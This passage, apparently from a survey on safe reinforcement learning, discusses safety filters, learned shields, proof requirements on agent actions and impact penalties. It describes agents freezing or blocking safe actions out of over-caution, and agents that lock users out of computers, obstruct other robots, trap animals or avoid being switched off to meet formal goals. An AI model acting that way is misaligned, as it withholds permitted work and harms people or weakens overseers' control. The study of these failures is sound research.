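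The comparison is with the best policy that has no chance of ever failing. An action with a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster is outside A_safe(s), however useful it is. If a model allowed a tiny probability that any pedestrian would lunge at the robot, a perfect filter might keep the robot frozen in the corridor. The theorem would still hold, because the best policy that never fails would also keep it frozen. If even standing still carried some risk, the safe set could be empty and the theorem would not apply. The theorem therefore rules out a loss of performance only relative to other policies that meet the same absolute standard, and in a crowd that standard may be too strict.

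### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a small two-wheeled car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated tasks. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed target without hitting four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it earned more reward for driving faster along a circle and staying closer to it, and it again had to avoid crossing a wall.

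They used two filters. The rollout filter simulated each proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy, and allowed the action if the simulated car stopped safely. The value filter used a neural network's estimate of whether the situation was safe. For comparison, they trained one agent without a filter, ending each run at the first violation, and another with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a method that allows violations up to a set limit. They ran each method five times, with 100,000 training steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle.

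The rollout filter allowed no violations in any run of either task. With the value filter there were some violations, but fewer than with either unfiltered method. In the Goal task, agents behind both filters reached about the same reward as the agent without a filter. CPO reached a much lower reward within the training budget and matched the others only after longer training. In the Circle task, the agent behind the rollout filter learned fastest and finished with a significantly higher reward than all the others, including CPO after extra training.

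A filter cannot raise the best achievable reward, so the higher result in the Circle task must come from better learning. Oh and colleagues suggest that the filter kept the agent from wasting its experience on collisions with the wall. Pranger and Könighofer saw a similar benefit in a small grid world with a patrolling adversary. The agent with a shield soon learned to reach its goal, while the agent without one kept getting caught.

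The experiments support the theorem only indirectly, partly because neither filter was perfect. The rollout filter could reject a safe action if the learned fallback did not stop the car within 100 steps, and the value filter made mistakes. The reward of the best safe policy in these tasks is also unknown, so the results show only that filtering did at least as well as two particular methods. The tasks were also favourable because stopping a car among stationary pillars is safe, unlike stopping on a motorway.

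### Filters that block safe actions

When the car's model guarantees only 4 m/s², its filter lacks the second property of a perfect filter because it changes a safe proposal of 20 m/s, so the theorem does not apply. The agent will never receive the reward for driving at that speed, however long it trains.

The proof can be adapted to show how much value an agent loses when a filter uses a safe set smaller than the largest one. Suppose the filter passes exactly the actions that keep the agent inside the smaller set. Replacing the largest set with the smaller one at each step of the proof shows that the agent can learn the best policy that stays inside the smaller set. Oh and colleagues do not state this result, but it follows by the same reasoning. The loss is the value of the best safe policy minus the value of the best policy within the smaller set.

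This performance loss can be zero even if the filter blocks many safe actions. In a town with a speed limit of 50 km/h (just under 14 m/s), the car with the cautious filter loses no speed. On an open road with the same visibility, it loses almost a third of its speed. A filter that blocks very little can still cause a large loss if it blocks the only door to the room where the robot has to work.

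In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance agents lose behind a safety filter, using a task where the best safe policy is known. The task resembles a simplified version of the braking example. A point moves along a line with limited acceleration and must stay between −1 and 1, but its reward increases toward 2 and −2, so the best safe policy is to drive up to the boundary and stop there. The researchers trained agents behind an exact filter and behind a rough one that ignored the limit on acceleration, and compared both with the best possible controller.

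| Controller | Return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | −219.37 | 100% |
| Exact filter | −219.40 | 100% |
| Rough filter, strict setting | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| Rough filter, loose setting | −187.46 | 0% |

The exact filter reduced the return by almost nothing, as the theorem predicts. The rough filter at its strict setting gave a return about 10% below the best possible and still allowed a few violations. At its loose setting the return was higher, but only because the point left the safe region in every run. Adjusting the strictness of a bad model thus traded lost return for violations, while a better model avoided both.

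The same paper compares two safety filters on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, which had to walk at a commanded speed while keeping every part of its body out of areas that represented people. One filter used a rough model of the robot's movement and was tested at four levels of strictness. The other, the paper's own method, learned from experience which actions were safe.

| Filter | Safe walks | Return | Share of unfiltered return |
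|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.37% | 2,428 | 100% |
| Rough model, strictest | 99.95% | 2,094 | 86% |
| Rough model, strict | 99.95% | 2,182 | 90% |
| Rough model, moderate | 99.71% | 2,362 | 97% |
| Rough model, loose | 94.80% | 2,373 | 98% |
| Learned | 99.95% | 2,365 | 97% |

At the same safety rate of 99.95%, the strictest rough filter reduced the return by 14% and the learned filter by only 3%. Some of this difference may come from training, because the robot trained with the learned filter, whereas the rough filter corrected a policy that had been trained without it.

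In a harder version of the task, someone pushed the robot at the start. The robot with the learned filter sometimes let itself fall over, away from the protected area, instead of trying to keep its balance. Its return fell to 80.0, against 115.5 with the strictest rough filter, while its safety rate was slightly higher (85.45% against 84.52%). Zhang, Singh and colleagues had defined safety as keeping clear of people, so falling counted as safe even though it is hardly a low-impact action for a humanoid robot.

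### Agents that have not practised with their filter

The theorem of Oh and colleagues applies only if the agent trains with the filter in place. The agent doesn't need to know how the filter works, but it has to experience the results. If designers add the filter after training, the agent keeps proposing actions that the filter rejects, and the actions the filter substitutes may not suit what the agent was trying to do.

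Adding a safety filter only after training can reduce performance more than a poor model does. Zhang, Singh and colleagues trained a policy without its filter in a task much like Circle, then added the filter. The return was 8.96, compared with 19.20 for a policy trained with the filter. Safety also fell slightly, from 100% to 98.44%.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang et al., 2026) extended the theorem to games between two robots. If both sides have perfect filters and reach an equilibrium with them in place, neither can do better by switching to another safe strategy. In the experiments, four-legged robots tried to reach a line past an opponent, and a robot lost at once if it fell, left the field or caused a collision. When both sides had the same task, adding a filter to policies trained without one raised the share of safe games by up to 22.4 percentage points but changed win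 rates by at most 7.4 points.

In the version with one attacker and one defender, the late filter lowered one method's win rate from 68.1% to 46.0%, while the method's share of safe games stayed at about 69%. The policies trained with the filter won 77.5% of their games, and 87.9% of their games were safe. The filters were learned approximations, and Wu, Yang and colleagues leave open what can be guaranteed when a filter is imperfect.

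This suggests that researchers should train an agent's suggester with the verifier before judging how much the proof requirement reduces performance. Otherwise, the agent may use its fallback most of the time, even though good provable actions exist.

### Shields built from learned models

An agent that isn't given an accurate model has to learn one, and a shield that is initially based on little information may prevent that learning. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent knows which results each action can have but not how likely they are. It counts how often each result occurs, calculates a range for each probability, and periodically builds a new shield from these ranges. Suppose the data suggest that an action has a 10% to 30% chance of leading to a failure, and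 the permitted risk is 20%. A shield based on the worst case blocks the action, and one based on the best case allows it.

In one task, the agent earns rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well that can drag it in. Without a shield, the final policy earned 30.35 but ended unsafely in 99.2% of runs. A shield computed from the true probabilities reduced the rate of unsafe runs to 4.5%, with a reward of 19.86. The standard learned shield, which assumed the worst case, had about the same rate, roughly 4%, but a reward of only 8.27. Both shields used the same rule and permitted risk, but the learned shield's reward was less than half as large because it had to work from estimates.

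The researchers also varied how many steps ahead the learned shield looked when it calculated risk.

| Steps ahead | Reward | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 50 | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 100 | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 1.24 | 1.5% |

Increasing the lookahead from 100 to 200 steps eliminated most of the agent's remaining reward and prevented only a few more failures. But in another environment, where the agent could slip into holes and had to return to the start, looking further ahead raised the reward from 48.50 to about 57 with almost no change in safety.

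Low rewards persist partly because the shield cannot distinguish actions known to be dangerous from actions the agent has hardly tried. It blocks both, so the agent never collects the data that would show which of the hardly tried actions are safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent bypass the shield on the 5% of steps when it explores at random, which makes training less safe. When they restricted exploration to actions the shield permitted, the agent missed better routes in two of the five environments, including the gravity task.

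A related problem arose in an aircraft collision-avoidance task. The agent found a mediocre route early and flew it so often that the shield came to rate it as relatively safe. The shield then kept the agent on that route, even though a safer one might have existed. This is a bias toward familiar actions, much like the one reusable lemmas create, but here it may have made the agent less safe.

Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, also learned a cautious safe set from data. They tested it on a simulated car that must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. With the shield, the share of runs without a violation rose from 30% to 100% for both learning methods. The number of runs that reached the goal, out of 30, rose from 23 to 28 for one method but fell from 23 to 20 for the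 other. They suggest that the number fell because the shield blocked some of the vigorous swings that the climb requires. A difference of three runs could easily be chance, but the explanation is plausible because cautious movements in this task often don't help the car climb out.

### Where the over-caution comes from

Two of these comparisons vary the accuracy of the filter's information while keeping the task and the safety requirement the same. On the line, the exact filter barely reduced performance, while the rough one reduced it by about 10%. At the gravity well, the shield with the true probabilities earned more than twice as much as the shield with estimated ones, at nearly the same risk. Over-caution therefore comes from the gap between the actions that a filter can identify as safe and those that are safe. It can also occur without a formal proof requirement, as it did in the robots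 that froze in crowds.

A proof requirement can still widen the gap. The learned filter on the humanoid robot was permissive because it relied on estimates, and Zhang, Singh and colleagues say it has no formal guarantee. About two of its 4,096 walks were unsafe. Similarly, an engineer who has measured braking of 8 m/s² in a thousand stops on dry roads could set an ordinary filter to 7.5 m/s² immediately. If the filter required proof, the engineer would first need an argument that also covered worn tyres and wet leaves.

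Waiting is sometimes right, because the brakes may deliver only 4 m/s² on a wet road. In the experiments, researchers can classify a blocked action as safe only because they know the true model. A designer who doesn't know it can't tell how much of a filter's caution is excessive. The sensible response is to seek the missing information, by testing the brakes or observing how people move, before concluding that the proof requirement is too strict.

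Evidence from safety filters probably understates the bias of an agent that must prove an improvement over its fallback. A filtered agent only has to show that it can avoid failure, and it may rely on experience for everything else. For example, a safety filter would have let the greenhouse agent sell its seedlings, because the sale was safe.

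## Actions that simplify the surroundings

An agent can test the parts of its surroundings that it cannot predict, or it can change them. It can remove a hazard, isolate it or fix it in place, as the hospital robot did when it locked the ward doors. Such an action is environment-simplifying, meaning that it changes the surroundings to make later events easier to reason about. It can have a large impact, and it can raise the provable lower bound on a plan's value while lowering the plan's true value.

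In *Simplifying the environment*, Sotala (2016) suggested that agents with very different goals would have a reason to simplify their surroundings. The more the parts of an environment interact, the harder they are to predict, so simpler surroundings let an agent pursue its goals with less computation. One of Sotala's examples is the Go program AlphaGo, which gives up points for moves that make the rest of the game easier to calculate. Losing those points may not matter, since the margin of victory doesn't affect who wins.

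A proof test gives an agent a second reason to simplify its surroundings. Suppose a simplifying step lowers a plan's value by c and its shortfall by r. The provable lower bound is the value minus the shortfall, so it changes by r − c. If r is greater than c, the plan becomes easier to approve even though its value falls by c.

### Proving that a successor will run as intended

Soares describes an agent whose missing knowledge concerns its surroundings. The agent is part of a causal graph, a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Its actions can determine which program runs at another point in the graph, so it can install a successor there. As in the argument of Fallenstein and Soares, the agent must prove that the successor's design, fallback and proof system are acceptable. But an excellent program is no use if it never runs, so Soares adds a further condition:

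P[A′ = π′(O′) | O = o, do(A := a)] = 1

Here π′ is the successor's program, O′ is what the successor observes, and A′ is what actually happens at the point where it should be running. The expression do(A := a) means the agent takes action a. In words, if the agent has observed o and takes a, the successor behaves exactly as its program prescribes, with probability 1.

Soares calls this a very strong requirement. Cosmic rays, unexpected failures or other agents trying to control the same point in the graph could all prevent the successor from running properly. An agent can meet the requirement in Botworld, a grid game whose robots can build other robots, if it knows the rules well enough. Real machines offer no such certainty, so Soares also gives a weaker condition. Let p be the probability that the installation fails and u the expected utility if it does. Let F be the expected utility of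 the old fallback, and F′ the expected utility if the installation works and the successor simply follows its own fallback. The agent must then prove:

p · u + (1 − p) · F′ ≥ F

The successor's fallback must therefore be good enough to make up for the chance that the successor doesn't run as intended. A cosmic ray no longer makes the proof impossible, but the theory must now place upper bounds on the probability and severity of failure. The agent could tighten these bounds by learning more about the site or by changing it. Soares does not discuss changing the site, so the following example goes beyond the paper.

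### Isolating the site

Suppose the old fallback is worth 0.5, the successor's fallback 0.7 and a failed installation 0. The successor would run on a shared computer, where other users might interfere. The agent can prove only that failure is at most 0.4 likely, so the bound is:

0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42

This is less than 0.5, so the verifier refuses the installation. The agent could isolate the site first, by disconnecting the network and locking out the other users. That costs 0.1, because the users lose a day's work, and it lets the agent prove that failure is at most 0.1 likely. The bound is now:

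0.9 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.53

The plan passes. But suppose the true failure rate was 0.05 with or without the other users. If the successor does exactly as well as its fallback, the options compare as follows.

| Option | Provable lower bound | True value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old fallback | not needed | 0.5 | allowed |
| Install directly | 0.42 | 0.665 | refused |
| Isolate, then install | 0.53 | 0.565 | allowed |

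Isolation lowered the true value by 0.1 and the shortfall by 0.21. It also locked people out of their computer to prevent unlikely interference.

The isolated installation is still better than the old fallback, so the proof test's guarantee holds. Once the verifier has rejected the direct installation, isolating the site is the best remaining choice. The harm arises because the test excludes the best plan and a disruptive step makes a similar plan provable.

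Isolation can also be the right choice. It is worthwhile if it lowers the real chance of failure by more than about 14 percentage points, since each point is worth 0.007. If the other users really would have ruined the installation 35% of the time, locking them out would have been sensible. An electrician who cuts the power before starting work also simplifies the surroundings, and this is a reasonable precaution.

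Better information would remove the need for isolation. If records of earlier installations justified a limit of 0.1 on the probability of failure, installing directly would have a bound of 0.63 and nobody would lose access. Making failure less harmful would also help. If the old fallback kept running after a failed installation, failure would be worth 0.5 instead of 0, and the bound for installing directly would be 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.62. By keeping good records and making failures recoverable, designers can make disruptive simplification less attractive without weakening the proof test.

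### The simplification has to pass as well

So far we have assumed that the agent knows the exact loss from isolation. If it could prove only that the loss was at most 0.2, the bound would be 0.63 − 0.2 = 0.43, and the verifier would reject the isolated installation too. In this example, isolation passes only if the agent can prove that the loss is at most 0.13.

This is a real restriction because an agent often knows as little about the value of an unpredictable thing as about its behaviour. The greenhouse agent's theory could not rule out that its seedlings were worth 100 if left alone, so it could not burn them to make the greenhouse easier to manage unless it could prove a benefit of at least 100.

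The proof test favours simplification only when the theory bounds the loss from the change more tightly than it bounds the danger the change removes. This could easily be true of the people in the hospital robot's way. If the designers assigned a small fixed penalty to each minute that somebody has to wait, the robot could prove that shutting people out incurs only a small penalty, but it still could not prove much about moving among them.

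A utility function that counts the damage limits simplification further. Suppose disconnecting the network also disables the building's fire alarm, which lowers utility by a further 0.3. If the utility function includes this loss, the bound for the isolated installation falls from 0.53 to 0.23 and the verifier refuses it. The verifier would also refuse it if the theory could prove only that the loss was between 0 and 0.3, since the proof has to cover the worst case. Uncertainty about the size of a counted harm therefore makes the agent more careful. But if the designers forgot the fire alarm when they defined the utility function, the bound stays at 0.53 and the plan passes.

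A pure safety rule has no term for value, so it may not limit simplification at all. Suppose a warehouse robot must never come within a metre of a moving forklift, and its theory contains only the forklift's top speed. The robot cannot prove that crossing the aisle is safe while the forklift is free to leave its bay. If the robot first blocks the bay with a heavy pallet, the proof becomes easy. The pallet also keeps the forklift idle all day, but the safety rule does not prohibit that.

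The robot's task might give it a reason to block the bay, even though the safety rule does not. If developers trained the robot behind a safety filter and rewarded it for deliveries, it could learn that the filter approves more of its proposed actions once the forklift is stuck. Even a perfect filter would not prevent this. Oh and colleagues prove that an agent can learn the best policy that never fails. If only deliveries are rewarded, that policy may include blocking the bay.

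### Guaranteed plans and obstructive robots

No known experiment shows an agent with a suggester and a verifier simplifying its surroundings to obtain a proof. The closest evidence comes from older planners and controllers that also had to guarantee their results.

In *An Exploration of Sensorless Manipulation*, Erdmann and Mason (1988) built a planner that finds how to turn an object to a known orientation without looking at it. The object lands in a tray at a random angle. As the tray tilts, the object slides along walls and into corners, which can reduce the number of possible orientations. For some objects, a sequence of tilts leaves only one. Erdmann and Mason ran the resulting programs on a tray attached to an industrial robot arm and reported that "sometimes the programs work". The simplification is harmless, but the object's final orientation is certain only within the planner's simple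 model of sliding.

Conformant planning extends this idea to other problems. A conformant planner must find a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every possible starting situation and whatever the actions' uncertain effects turn out to be. Cimatti and Roveri (2011), in *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking*, illustrate it with two packages, one of which contains a bomb. Dunking the right package in a toilet disarms the bomb, but each dunking may clog the toilet, and nobody can dunk a package in a clogged toilet. Flushing clears it. The goal is a disarmed bomb and a clear toilet, and the planner doesn't know which package holds the bomb or whether the toilet is clogged at the start. One of the two shortest guaranteed plans is:

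flush, dunk package 1, flush, dunk package 2, flush

The other plan dunks the packages in the opposite order. The first flush only makes sure the toilet is clear, and it changes nothing if the toilet already was. A planner that knew the toilet was clear and which package held the bomb could just dunk that package and flush, so up to three of the five steps are needed only because the planner lacks this information. The plan removes only the uncertainty that matters to the goal, so the planner still doesn't know afterwards which package held the bomb.

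The plan soaks both packages, including the harmless one. That is sensible with a bomb, but the planner would produce the same plan if the only danger were a leaking pen, because a yes-or-no goal includes no measure of how bad the threat is or how much a ruined package matters. Cimatti and Roveri demand certainty and reject "reckless" plans because trying an action in the wrong conditions can be fatal, for example when someone starts to repair an electrical device that may still be live.

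A more troubling case comes from reactive synthesis, in which software automatically builds a controller from a logical specification. The specification usually has the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the system meets these guarantees". Every controller the software produces satisfies this formula, so the formula has much the same role as a target theorem. But an "if" statement is also true when its first half is false, so a controller can satisfy the formula by making the environment break the assumptions.

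*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a coach who promises to win a match provided that none of the team's players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes. In one of the paper's formal examples, a system must answer every request, assuming that requests keep coming and that nobody repeats a request before receiving an answer. The system can satisfy the specification by never answering, because the environment then has to break one of the two assumptions.

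*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) describes a robot that satisfies its specification by obstructing another robot. The two share a six-cell maze with a narrow middle that both must pass through, and each has two corners that it should keep visiting forever. The first robot's specification assumes that the second will keep visiting its own corners, and so will always move out of the way eventually. The first robot could reach its corners by waiting its turn, but a synthesis tool called slugs produced a different strategy. Once the second robot has moved to the upper part of the maze, the first drives into the lower corner that the second needs and stays there forever. This makes the assumption false, so the first robot satisfies the formula even though it never visits its own corners again.

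According to Majumdar and colleagues, synthesis tools regularly produce such strategies. The robot falsifies an assumption, whereas the agent that isolated the computer raised a provable bound on value. The case is still close to the forklift example, because a formal requirement allowed a permanent obstruction without accounting for its harm.

Bloem and colleagues propose "Cooperate!" as one of four goals for synthesised systems, meaning that a system should, where possible, allow or help the environment to meet the assumptions made about it. Majumdar and colleagues formalise part of this goal by requiring that the environment always have some way to meet the assumptions about what will keep happening. With this requirement, their algorithm produces the strategy in which the robots take turns, and its computing time grows with problem size at the same rate as before.

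A specification usually sets conditions on a single sequence of events. The new requirement cannot take that form because it concerns what remains possible. Forbidding collisions or counting completed tours would not be equivalent. For the warehouse robot, the corresponding rule would be that the forklift must always have a way out of its bay.

### Agents rewarded for predictability

Other research studies agents whose goal is predictability itself. This work involves no proof test, but it shows what happens when an agent benefits from fewer surprises.

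Predictive-processing theories hold that the mind's core aim is to minimise errors in predicting experience. Critics object that the best way to do this would be to sit in a dark, quiet room, which people and animals generally don't do. Friston, Thornton and Clark discussed this "dark-room problem" in 2012, in a dialogue between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. The physicist replies that surprise depends on what a creature's model predicts as well as on what it senses. A football fan who finds the ground empty receives very little stimulation but is still surprised. A creature that expects a varied life will also find a dark room surprising and leave, whereas animals that evolved in caves may stay.

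In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), Sun and Firestone accept that this reply explains why someone would leave the room, but worry that it explains too much. If people leave dark rooms because they predict that they will leave, and dance because they predict that they won't stand still, then no behaviour could count against the theory. This flexibility doesn't arise for an agent under a proof test, because its designers fix the theory and the utility function in advance.

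A proof test also doesn't reward predictability for its own sake. Sun and Firestone quote the philosopher Colin Klein's forecast for someone lying in the dark, "I will get more and more hungry, and then die". This future is easy to predict, but it would score very low on a utility function that gives weight to the person's survival. No proof could show that it was at least as good as a fallback in which the person eats. Simplifying the surroundings may narrow the range of outcomes, but it helps an agent pass the test only if it raises the lowest value that the theory cannot rule out.

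*SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng et al., 2019) used reinforcement learning to train agents to avoid surprise. As an agent acts, it fits a statistical model to the situations it has encountered so far in the current run. Its reward for the next situation s is log p(s), where p(s) is the probability the model assigns to s, so it receives more reward for familiar situations than for unusual ones.

Berseth and colleagues chose environments that become disordered unless the agent acts. In Tetris, blocks pile up in changing patterns, so the agent learned to clear rows and eventually played almost perfectly without any reward for its score. In a shooting game, agents learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, and to stay on a pedestal while objects hit it. In a haunted house, an agent with an added reward for exploration searched for doors that led to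 a room its pursuers could not enter. Searching exposed it to more surprise at first but much less later. Berseth and colleagues expect simple, passive behaviour in static environments, where an agent can avoid surprise by doing very little.

These agents mostly protected themselves from disorder, some by moving somewhere calmer. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which involved several of the same researchers, examines when an agent retreats and when it takes control. One of its environments has an empty room and a room with moving particles. The agent sees only a small area around itself and can permanently stop a particle by tagging it. Its behaviour depended on the reward.

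| What the reward favours | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|
| Familiar observations, as in SMiRL | Often hides in the empty room |
| Gaining information about the surroundings | Finds the particles and watches them |
| Certain and stable beliefs about the surroundings | Finds the particles and stops them |

In other environments, agents with the third kind of reward hunted down and shot monsters, or froze a bouncing box. Agents that were also rewarded for gaining information tended to trap the box against a wall without freezing it, perhaps because a box that still moved a little kept providing information.

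Hiding works for the first agent because particles it can't see don't affect its reward. An agent that must prove something about expected utility is usually more like the third, because its utility function can depend on things it can't see. If a plan might cause a fire in the next room, leaving the building does not improve the provable bound. The agent has to learn more about the danger, reduce it or choose another plan. Unknowns that are the same under the plan and the fallback cancel out, so the agent has no such reason to interfere with things its plan doesn't affect.

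Watching a danger can take less effort than removing it, but knowledge about moving things soon goes out of date. The agent in the two rooms found it hard to keep several particles in view, but a stopped particle stays where it is, so the agent doesn't have to keep watching it. The incentive to simplify is therefore likely to be strongest for things that keep moving and that the agent's theory predicts badly, such as people, animals and other robots.

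Rhinehart and colleagues warn that several robots rewarded for reducing uncertainty, as their own agents were, might learn to trap or disable one another, and that an agent near living things might learn to trap or destroy them, unless it judged that cooperation would reduce future uncertainty more. Their agents had no other reward that could have counted against doing so. An agent under a proof test would have to prove that the trap was no worse than its fallback, but this requirement protects an animal only if the agent's utility function gives some weight to what happens to the animal.

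## Proof requirements compared with explicit limits on impact

A proof test may allow an agent to trap an animal but forbid a robot to walk across a ward, depending on the theory and the utility function. Some people could still welcome the bias toward provable actions as a rough safeguard. Another approach is to measure how much each action changes the world and limit that impact directly.

### Reasons to welcome the bias

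Some mistakes are permanent, whereas a missed benefit is often still available later. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers misspecified its reward. They can correct the reward immediately, but that doesn't repair the equipment.

Suppose a plan gains 10 if it works and permanently loses 1,000 if it fails, and the chance of failure is 2%. Acting at once is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −10.2 on average. If a month of analysis reduces the payoff by 1 and shows whether the plan will work, waiting is worth 0.98 × 10 − 1 = 8.8. But if the chance of failure is only one in 10,000, acting at once is worth about 9.9 and waiting about 9.0. And if the analysis never settles the question, the agent loses 1 and gains nothing. The argument for waiting therefore holds only when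 there is both a serious chance of permanent loss and a realistic prospect of a proof.

The argument is stronger when the system suggesting plans is untrusted, because a hostile system will look for plans with flaws that nobody has examined. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that even an AI system whose workings nobody understands should have to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. They consider infrastructure based on such proofs worth "a fair amount of inconvenience" and possibly great expense.

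Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find that way. They base this on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that a statement true in every situation satisfying a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms, and on the fact that computers have a finite number of states.

This is right for a computer that the axioms describe completely. For the hospital robot, the missing proof means only that the axioms don't rule out an unlikely situation in which people keep walking into it. The conclusion also doesn't follow when a proof exists but exceeds the budget. Treating unproved actions as dangerous makes most sense when an adversary, such as a hacker, can choose which possibility comes about and wants to cause harm. A nurse on a ward round isn't trying to make the robot hit someone.

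*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of designs, in which a verifier provides a guarantee that an AI system meets a safety specification according to a model of the world. The guarantee can be a proof or, for example, a bound on the probability of failure. Where feasible, the model should be a conservative over-approximation, which allows for everything that could really happen and perhaps more. The specification can be conservative too, so that meeting it is sufficient but not necessary for safety. Some safe actions will therefore fail verification.

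Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theoretical understanding later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. As the theory improved, engineers could safely build more kinds of bridge. They did not reduce failures by limiting themselves to designs that people in the 1870s could analyse.

The argument from permanent mistakes supports caution about irreversible actions, but a provable action can be irreversible. The greenhouse agent could easily justify demolishing the empty shed next door, which can't be undone. A proof that the agent can still recover would address the worry more directly. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, describes a design with an advanced controller and a simpler backup. The advanced controller may act as long as the backup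 could still return the system to safety, so each proof has to cover only a couple of steps. The hospital robot could then enter the ward a step at a time, provided it could always back out. This would allow more good actions than requiring a proof about the whole crossing, but only actions the robot can interrupt. It would exclude jumping over a gap, for example, because the robot can't turn back in mid-air.

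### What the bias costs

How much usefulness is lost depends on how crude the provable test is. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to run only with a proof of safety. Zac Hatfield-Dodds replies in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that proving a sequence safe for humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. If regulators imposed the requirement anyway, the machines would make almost nothing.

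*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a cruder condition that might be provable. Showing that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell would be enough to guarantee that it cannot infect people. The post acknowledges that this condition would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. To recover some of the lost benefits, it suggests developing antibodies against the suspect proteins and refusing only the sequences for which no antibody can work. Each refinement needs new science, so the loss may last a long time.

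Some missed benefits also can't be recovered later. Dalrymple and colleagues propose an AI agent that designs ways to stabilise the climate and must verify that its designs don't damage ecosystems. If no design passes, greenhouse gases keep accumulating, and some of the resulting damage may be as permanent as the damage from a bad design.

These losses put pressure on developers to drop the requirement. Dalrymple and colleagues recognise that developers have an incentive to disregard any costly safety measure, and call the cost a "safety tax". They expect it to fall because developers can reuse specifications and verification methods from one system to the next. Reuse means that producing proofs takes less work, but it doesn't help with good actions that have no proof, and users lose the benefit of such an action each time the requirement blocks one.

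Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance when verified software replaces a neural network that does the same job. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at the things machine learning does best, and expects that some tasks will still need another way to handle the risks. Breen and colleagues' experiment produced slow verified programs, which fits Hatfield-Dodds's view better, although Henniger and colleagues got much faster programs by asking for them. If a large performance gap remains, a strict proof requirement may simply move risky work to systems that have no verifier.

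The requirement can also influence which jobs people give to such agents. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends the approach for electrical grids and supply chains, but describes it as less suitable for chatbots and for problems that depend on individual people's behaviour. Where a model must include people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest defining a set of possible behaviours for each person and verifying safety for every behaviour in the set. If the set is wide, this is the kind of worst-case reasoning that made robots stop moving in crowds.

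Specifications are under similar pressure, since designers can require only what they can state formally, and a narrow rule about speed or spending is much easier to write than a definition of harm. Hatfield-Dodds adds that a proof about a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for an imperfect model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least:

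(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this is about 90% for 100 steps but 37% for 1,000. A designer who insists on a fixed level of confidence will therefore approve short plans more readily than long ones, even if the long ones are no more dangerous.

A verified answer could also have hidden harmful effects. To guard against this, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only one that meets the specification. The AI could then only give that answer or decline. This would stop the suggester from choosing among passing actions. But most everyday tasks have many acceptable answers. A delivery schedule, for example, becomes unique only if the specification asks for something like the cheapest one and includes a rule for breaking ties. Proving that a schedule is the cheapest is much harder than proving that it is acceptable. The post also allows a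 weaker version that only limits how much choice the AI has.

### Measuring impact directly

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how far the result of an action is from a baseline and subtract a multiple of this difference from the agent's reward. Their measure, relative reachability, depends on which states of the world the agent can still bring about. Let R(s; x) be a number from 0 to 1 for how easily the agent can get from state s to state x. If s is the actual state and s′ the baseline state, the penalty is:

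d(s; s′) = the average over all states x of max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Suppose the hospital ward has two doors, each either open or locked, and we ignore everything else, so there are four possible states. The robot can still bring about all four if it does nothing, or if it locks both doors but keeps the key. If it glues both doors shut, only one state remains, so the penalty is 3/4. Gluing one door leaves two states, so the penalty is 2/4. A cruder measure based only on whether the robot can get back to the baseline would give the maximum penalty in both cases, so a robot that had glued one door would have no reason to avoid gluing the other.

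In this calculation, locking the doors with a key has no penalty because the robot can undo it. Krakovna and colleagues also allow discounting, which makes a state count as less reachable the longer it takes to reach. If each door takes one step to lock or unlock and each step multiplies reachability by 0.9, locking both doors has a penalty of about 0.05.

Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces reachable states with a list of auxiliary goals. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most that the agent could still achieve on goal i after taking action a in state s, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty adds up the changes:

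penalty(s, a) = the sum over all auxiliary goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent then maximises:

R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

Here R is the ordinary reward, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the scale can be the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅). Unlike relative reachability, which counts only decreases, this penalty also counts increases, because an agent that avoids being switched off becomes better able to achieve most goals.

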